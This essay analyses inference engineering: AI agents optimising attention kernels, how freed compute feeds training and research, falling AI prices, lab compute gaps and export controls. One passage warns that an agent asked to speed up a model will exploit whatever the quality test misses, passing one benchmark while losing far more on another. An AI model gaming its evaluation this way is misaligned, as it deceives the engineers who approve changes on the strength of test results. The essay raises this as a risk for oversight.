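An agent was able to try 92 versions of sparse attention in 18 hours because the model was already trained. Choosing an attention design before training takes much more compute. MiniMax had to train three large models to compare dense and sparse attention. An agent could have written the code for all three, but it would still have had to wait for the training runs. Testing on small models takes less compute but can give misleading results, as it did for MiniMax's linear attention. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can turn an expert's design into an efficient kernel, not whether they can choose the design.

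Faults that affect a few of a provider's servers are hard for a different reason. The loop needs a test that fails, and the engineers investigating Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 didn't have one. An agent could search months of code changes faster than a person. It could also check the top-k operation thoroughly once somebody suspected it, but most of the work was identifying that operation as a suspect.

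Judging quality loss is perhaps the most dangerous part to hand over, because an agent will take advantage of whatever the test misses. If a company asked an agent to speed up GLM-5.3 and checked quality only with LongBench-v2, the agent could adopt HiSA's block search, and nobody would notice the much larger loss that Park and Hwu found on RULER.

HeyGen could avoid this problem because its new decoder had to reproduce the original video almost exactly. A language model with 4-bit weights or sparse attention will write different text from the original, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Together gives its customers some protection by requiring an engineer to approve every change the agents make before it goes live. But the engineer can judge a change only from the code and the test results, and Anthropic's engineers also thought removing their workaround was safe.

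## How much does inference know-how contribute to AI progress?

Inference engineering gets more output from the same chips. This doesn't directly make a model more capable, but the developer can use the gain to build a better model or to earn money for more chips. How much this adds to progress depends on what share of the developer's computing goes to inference and how much its models improve with extra computing.

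### Routes from cheaper inference to better models

Inference know-how contributes most directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. If, for example, this takes 70 per cent of the time in each round of training, making it twice as fast cuts the round to 65 per cent of its former length, so the same chips complete 1.54 times as many rounds in the same time.

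Cheaper inference also lets a model reason for longer before it answers. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how much recent progress came with higher spending on inference. They measured scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A score of 50 per cent is 0 on this scale, and 73 per cent is about 1.

The best-value models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, improved by 1.30 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the cost of running the test held constant, they improved by only 0.68 a year. The difference was smaller for competition maths (2.6 against 2.2) and programming (1.1 against 0.89). These are correlations, and a model can cost more because it is larger or because it reasons for longer, so longer reasoning probably explains only part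 of the difference.

Developers who want to train agents on tasks that last for hours need long contexts, which sparse attention makes practical. They also need to run many experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that most of the computing at AI labs goes to experiments, and an experiment on a reasoning model involves a lot of inference. Gundlach and colleagues add that when leading models become more expensive to run, developers get feedback on their changes more slowly.

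### How much computing a faster engine frees

Suppose a developer has 100 chips and uses 60 of them to serve customers. If its engineers double the throughput, 30 chips can do the same work and the other 30 are free. In general, if a share s of the computing goes to inference and throughput rises by a factor g, inference now needs only s ÷ g, which leaves

> Freed share = s × (1 − 1 ÷ g)

The 60 per cent and the doubling are illustrative, and the table assumes that the developer gives all the freed chips to training and research. The best source for a real value of s is the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier.

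| Share of computing used for serving | Freed if throughput doubles | Growth in research computing if throughput doubles | Growth if throughput quadruples | Most growth possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (illustrative) | 30% | 1.75 times | 2.13 times | 2.5 times |
| 44% (Anthropic, early 2025) | 22% | 1.39 times | 1.59 times | 1.79 times |
| 27% (Anthropic, early 2026) | 13.5% | 1.18 times | 1.28 times | 1.37 times |

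The last column is 1 ÷ (1 − s), which could be reached only if serving used no computing. Even then, a developer with Anthropic's current split would have only 37 per cent more computing for research.

But 27 per cent is too low for all inference, because it leaves out free use of Claude, which could add as much as 7 percentage points. It also leaves out the attempts that models write during reinforcement learning, the tests that researchers run and the staff's own use of Claude, all of which count as research costs. OpenAI's accounts show a similar split for 2025, with $7.5 billion for cost of revenue and $19.18 billion for research and development (Jacobs, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). Those totals cover more than computing, so they are only a rough check.

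A developer may also prefer to use the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic says demand exceeds its computing capacity, so a faster inference engine would let it sell more. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while its computing and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08. Better engineering probably contributed, but demand also grew much faster than the capacity Anthropic had ordered 12 to 18 months ahead.

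OpenAI's experience shows that buying expensive computing capacity can cancel out an engineering gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, citing The Information, reports that the company's inference costs quadrupled in 2025 and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Demand had exceeded expectations, and OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice.

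### What extra training compute buys

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much models improve with training compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

> Log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

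The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term captures what one company does better than others on average, which the researchers call its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of training compute. The last period's term is 0.69, so reaching a given score in early 2023 took 7.5 times as much training compute as in late 2024.

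The table shows how much each of these parts contributed to two changes: the rise in the best score, and the fall in size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 per cent. The scores are adjusted for guessing, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
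| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times as much | About a fiftieth as much |
| Effect of compute (log-odds) | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

By this method, training compute accounts for 77 per cent of the performance of the best early model and 88 per cent of the best late one. The researchers summarise this as 80 to 90 per cent at the frontier. Skill matters much more for small models. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

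The data end in March 2025. They exclude reasoning models because the researchers didn't know how much compute those models used while answering. The training compute figures for large closed models such as GPT-4.5 are outside estimates, but the main results hold without those models.

The regression also measures how efficiently developers use training compute, not how efficiently they serve models. A kernel that halves the cost of serving changes neither a model's score nor its training compute, so it has no direct effect on the results. If the developer uses the freed chips to train a larger model, the improvement is counted in the 80 to 90 per cent attributed to compute, even though inference engineers contributed to it.

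The equation gives a rough value for that contribution. Using 1.75 times as much training compute adds 0.19 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. Using 1.18 times as much raises the same score to about 51.5 per cent. Each doubling of throughput provides a gain like this only once. By comparison, Anthropic's total spending on computing rose 3.8-fold in one year.

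### Why prices fall

Better inference engineering is only one of several reasons the price of AI is falling. To separate them, Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark, using the lowest prices any provider charged between April 2024 and November 2025. For the best-value models, the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7 a year on AIME, a maths competition.

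Anyone can serve an open-weight model, so the researchers assumed its price stays close to the cost of serving it. If prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight ones, the difference would then reflect competition reducing closed labs' margins. They also divided out the yearly fall in hardware prices. The first three rows of the table multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

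| Yearly factor | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Everything else | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues call the third row algorithmic progress and put it at about threefold a year. The figure is very uncertain. The 90 per cent confidence interval on GPQA-Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8, and if all open models are included, not just the best-value ones, the factor is 0.85, which means no progress. The hardware figure is also doubtful. For it, the researchers assume that costs fall by 30 per cent a year, but according to the title of the Epoch AI page they cite, performance per dollar improves by around 30 per cent. That is a factor of 1.3, which would raise the GPQA-Diamond remainder to 3.5.

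The bigger problem is that "everything else" includes smaller models, better training data and mixtures of experts as well as better serving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of it comes from distillation. As the largest models improve, developers use them to teach small ones, which then reach scores that used to require a large model. The post argues that kernels, quantisation and speculative decoding contribute less. They might make a careless first version 20 times as efficient, but they can't produce the same gain every few years, because a chip's utilisation can't exceed 100%.

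The post's writer admits they have no experience training language models, but the price data give the argument some support. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. A better serving engine should make both groups cheaper by a similar factor, so most of the difference probably comes from the models or companies' margins.

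Measuring the effect of better serving alone requires keeping the model and the chip the same. Shan and colleagues did this for six weeks with DeepSeek-V4 on Nvidia's B200, where software changes raised output per megawatt by about 1.7 times. This large gain started from launch-day software, so it is unlikely to recur every six weeks. Running one open model on one type of chip with each year's version of vLLM would give a better long-term figure.

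The causes of more recent price cuts are no easier to separate. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, through "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency". It also said it had preserved its margins. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Anthropic therefore probably did not lower its prices by accepting thinner margins, but the efficiency could come from the model, the serving software or the chips.

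### If AI systems do the research

Inference would matter more if AI systems did much of the research, because a lab's chips would then limit how many of those systems it could run. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks under what conditions progress could keep accelerating without additional chips or human researchers.

In his model, this requires AI systems both to become capable of a larger share of research tasks and to do more work per unit of inference compute. Neither is enough alone. If AI could do half the tasks at no cost, people would still have to do the other half, which would limit the rise in research output to 5.9-fold under Tadepalli's central assumptions. If AI kept learning new tasks but never became more efficient, a fixed number of chips would run a fixed number of artificial researchers, while new ideas got harder to find.

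For each kind of improvement, he calculates a ratio that must be greater than 1. The efficiency ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which he measures by the number of staff at AI labs. He estimates that efficiency grows 2.51-fold a year and staff 2.36-fold. Growth compounds, so the ratio uses logarithms:

> ln(2.51) ÷ ln(2.36) = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

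This is only just enough, while the capability ratio, at 3.45, leaves much more room. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because the data are noisy and describe the past.

Tadepalli's efficiency estimate relies mainly on the 3.2-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond, which he combines with three estimates from training. His figure therefore counts distillation and better data along with better serving. If serving improvements do reach a limit, they could speed up this process for a while but not sustain it. Distillation might not sustain it either, because a small model needs a better large model to learn from. Tadepalli leaves the computing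 used to train large models out of his analysis.

### Can skill make up for a tenfold gap in computing?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In an essay, Epoch AI considers whether labs like MiniMax and Z.ai can make up for such a gap by using their computing more efficiently. It stresses that efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both labs adopt the same trick.

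The freed-compute formula gives a rough estimate of how much serving skill alone could help a smaller lab. Suppose one lab has ten times as many chips as another and both use 60 per cent of them for serving. If only the smaller lab doubles its serving throughput, the larger lab's advantage in research computing falls from 10 times to 5.7 times. Even if the smaller lab needed no chips for serving, the advantage would still be 4 times. If the serving share were 27 per cent, Anthropic's figure, that minimum would be 7.3 times. Faster inference within the smaller lab's research would narrow the gap further, but only for as long as the larger lab failed to copy it.

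Epoch AI doubts that labs with few chips will invent better methods faster than their rivals. A shortage of chips may push them to take risks on efficient designs, but they also need computing power to test new methods, and richer labs pay higher salaries. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of computing power, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

Copying an advance is easier than making it first. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. But richer labs can copy too. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their need for research compute.

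The essay presents distillation as the most promising option, since it mainly helps the lab that is behind. It gives a rough guess that the saving could be several-fold, though less than tenfold for a model with broad abilities. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 92.8 per cent on the MATH benchmark, close to R1's 97.3, but only 49.1 on GPQA, against R1's 71.5. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the computing power probably can't compete at the frontier, but doesn't rule it out.

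The opposing view starts from how close these labs already are, a point Shlegeris made about open-weight developers, whose models have recently been only about four months behind. Compute alone also doesn't produce a good model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes large training runs as a sophisticated engineering challenge that requires talented researchers. It also cites a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019. A lab with few chips can therefore reach an old standard, but labs with more chips can use the same improvements to set a new one.

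### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a lab doing well with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, so skill may have offset the tenfold gap. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and according to the essay, learning to train reasoning models improved labs' efficiency much more than most innovations do.

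Mertens and colleagues give DeepSeek less credit. From a regression, they estimate that it used training compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with about 6 times for Google and 60 for Microsoft. A rough 95 per cent interval for DeepSeek runs from 0.6 to 8, so it may have had no advantage. The data also exclude R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

DeepSeek's skill in serving is better documented, and it could have freed a useful amount of computing. DeepSeek published figures for one day in February 2025, when its service used about 1,800 GPUs on average. If less efficient software would have needed twice as many, DeepSeek's skill saved about 1,800 GPUs. Over 64 days, those GPUs could have supplied the 2.8 million GPU-hours needed to train DeepSeek-V3. For a company of that size, efficient serving could free enough computing for several such training runs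 a year.

It would still not have closed the gap with the richest labs. At DeepSeek's figure of $2 per GPU-hour, 1,800 GPUs cost about $32 million a year, while Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. DeepSeek also published its methods, so its competitors could use them. On this evidence, efficiency can keep a lab with fewer chips within months of the leaders, but DeepSeek hasn't shown that efficiency can put such a lab ahead.

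### Export controls and secrecy

If computing power matters most, limits on chip sales can hold a country's labs back at the frontier, and better engineering only softens the effect. Epoch AI expects the gap between American and Chinese labs not to narrow much in the next two or three years, partly because of export controls and partly because China can't quickly make enough chips. It is less sure about later years. Chinese labs can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and efficient software makes each chip more useful.

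If efficiency matters more, controls may protect a lead without keeping any particular ability out of reach for long. Over the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, the training compute of the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50. With smaller developers included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000. Controls could then be enough for a government that wants its own labs to stay ahead, but not for one that wants to stop others from ever having a dangerous ability.

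The type of chip matters as well as the quantity. Nvidia's H20, which Ant Group uses to serve DeepSeek-R1, calculates much more slowly than an H100 but reads memory slightly faster. A rule that limits only calculation speed therefore slows training and prefill much more than decode. As reinforcement learning and AI research come to depend on decode, chips suited to serving customers become more useful for developing models. Epoch AI also expects labs with more computing power to run more AI systems on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability between labs even if the gap in chips stays the same.

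*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists open research problems, including how developers could protect algorithmic secrets and how governments could help. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt dangerous AI development. If governments enforced a halt by monitoring chips, leaks of better algorithms could undermine it, because they would let a group do more with any hardware that inspectors had missed.

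The case for guarding inference methods is weaker at present. Most of them are public, and a kernel written for Google's TPUs is of little use to someone with Huawei's chips. A lab that stole these methods because it was short of chips could free up only chips it uses for inference. The case would be stronger if AI systems did most of the research, because stolen software that doubled throughput would let a lab run twice as many of those systems on the same hardware.

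Hiding kernels also does nothing to prevent distillation, which Epoch AI thinks helps labs with few chips the most. A leading lab could make distillation harder by keeping its best models for itself or for selected customers, but would lose some of the revenue that pays for its chips.
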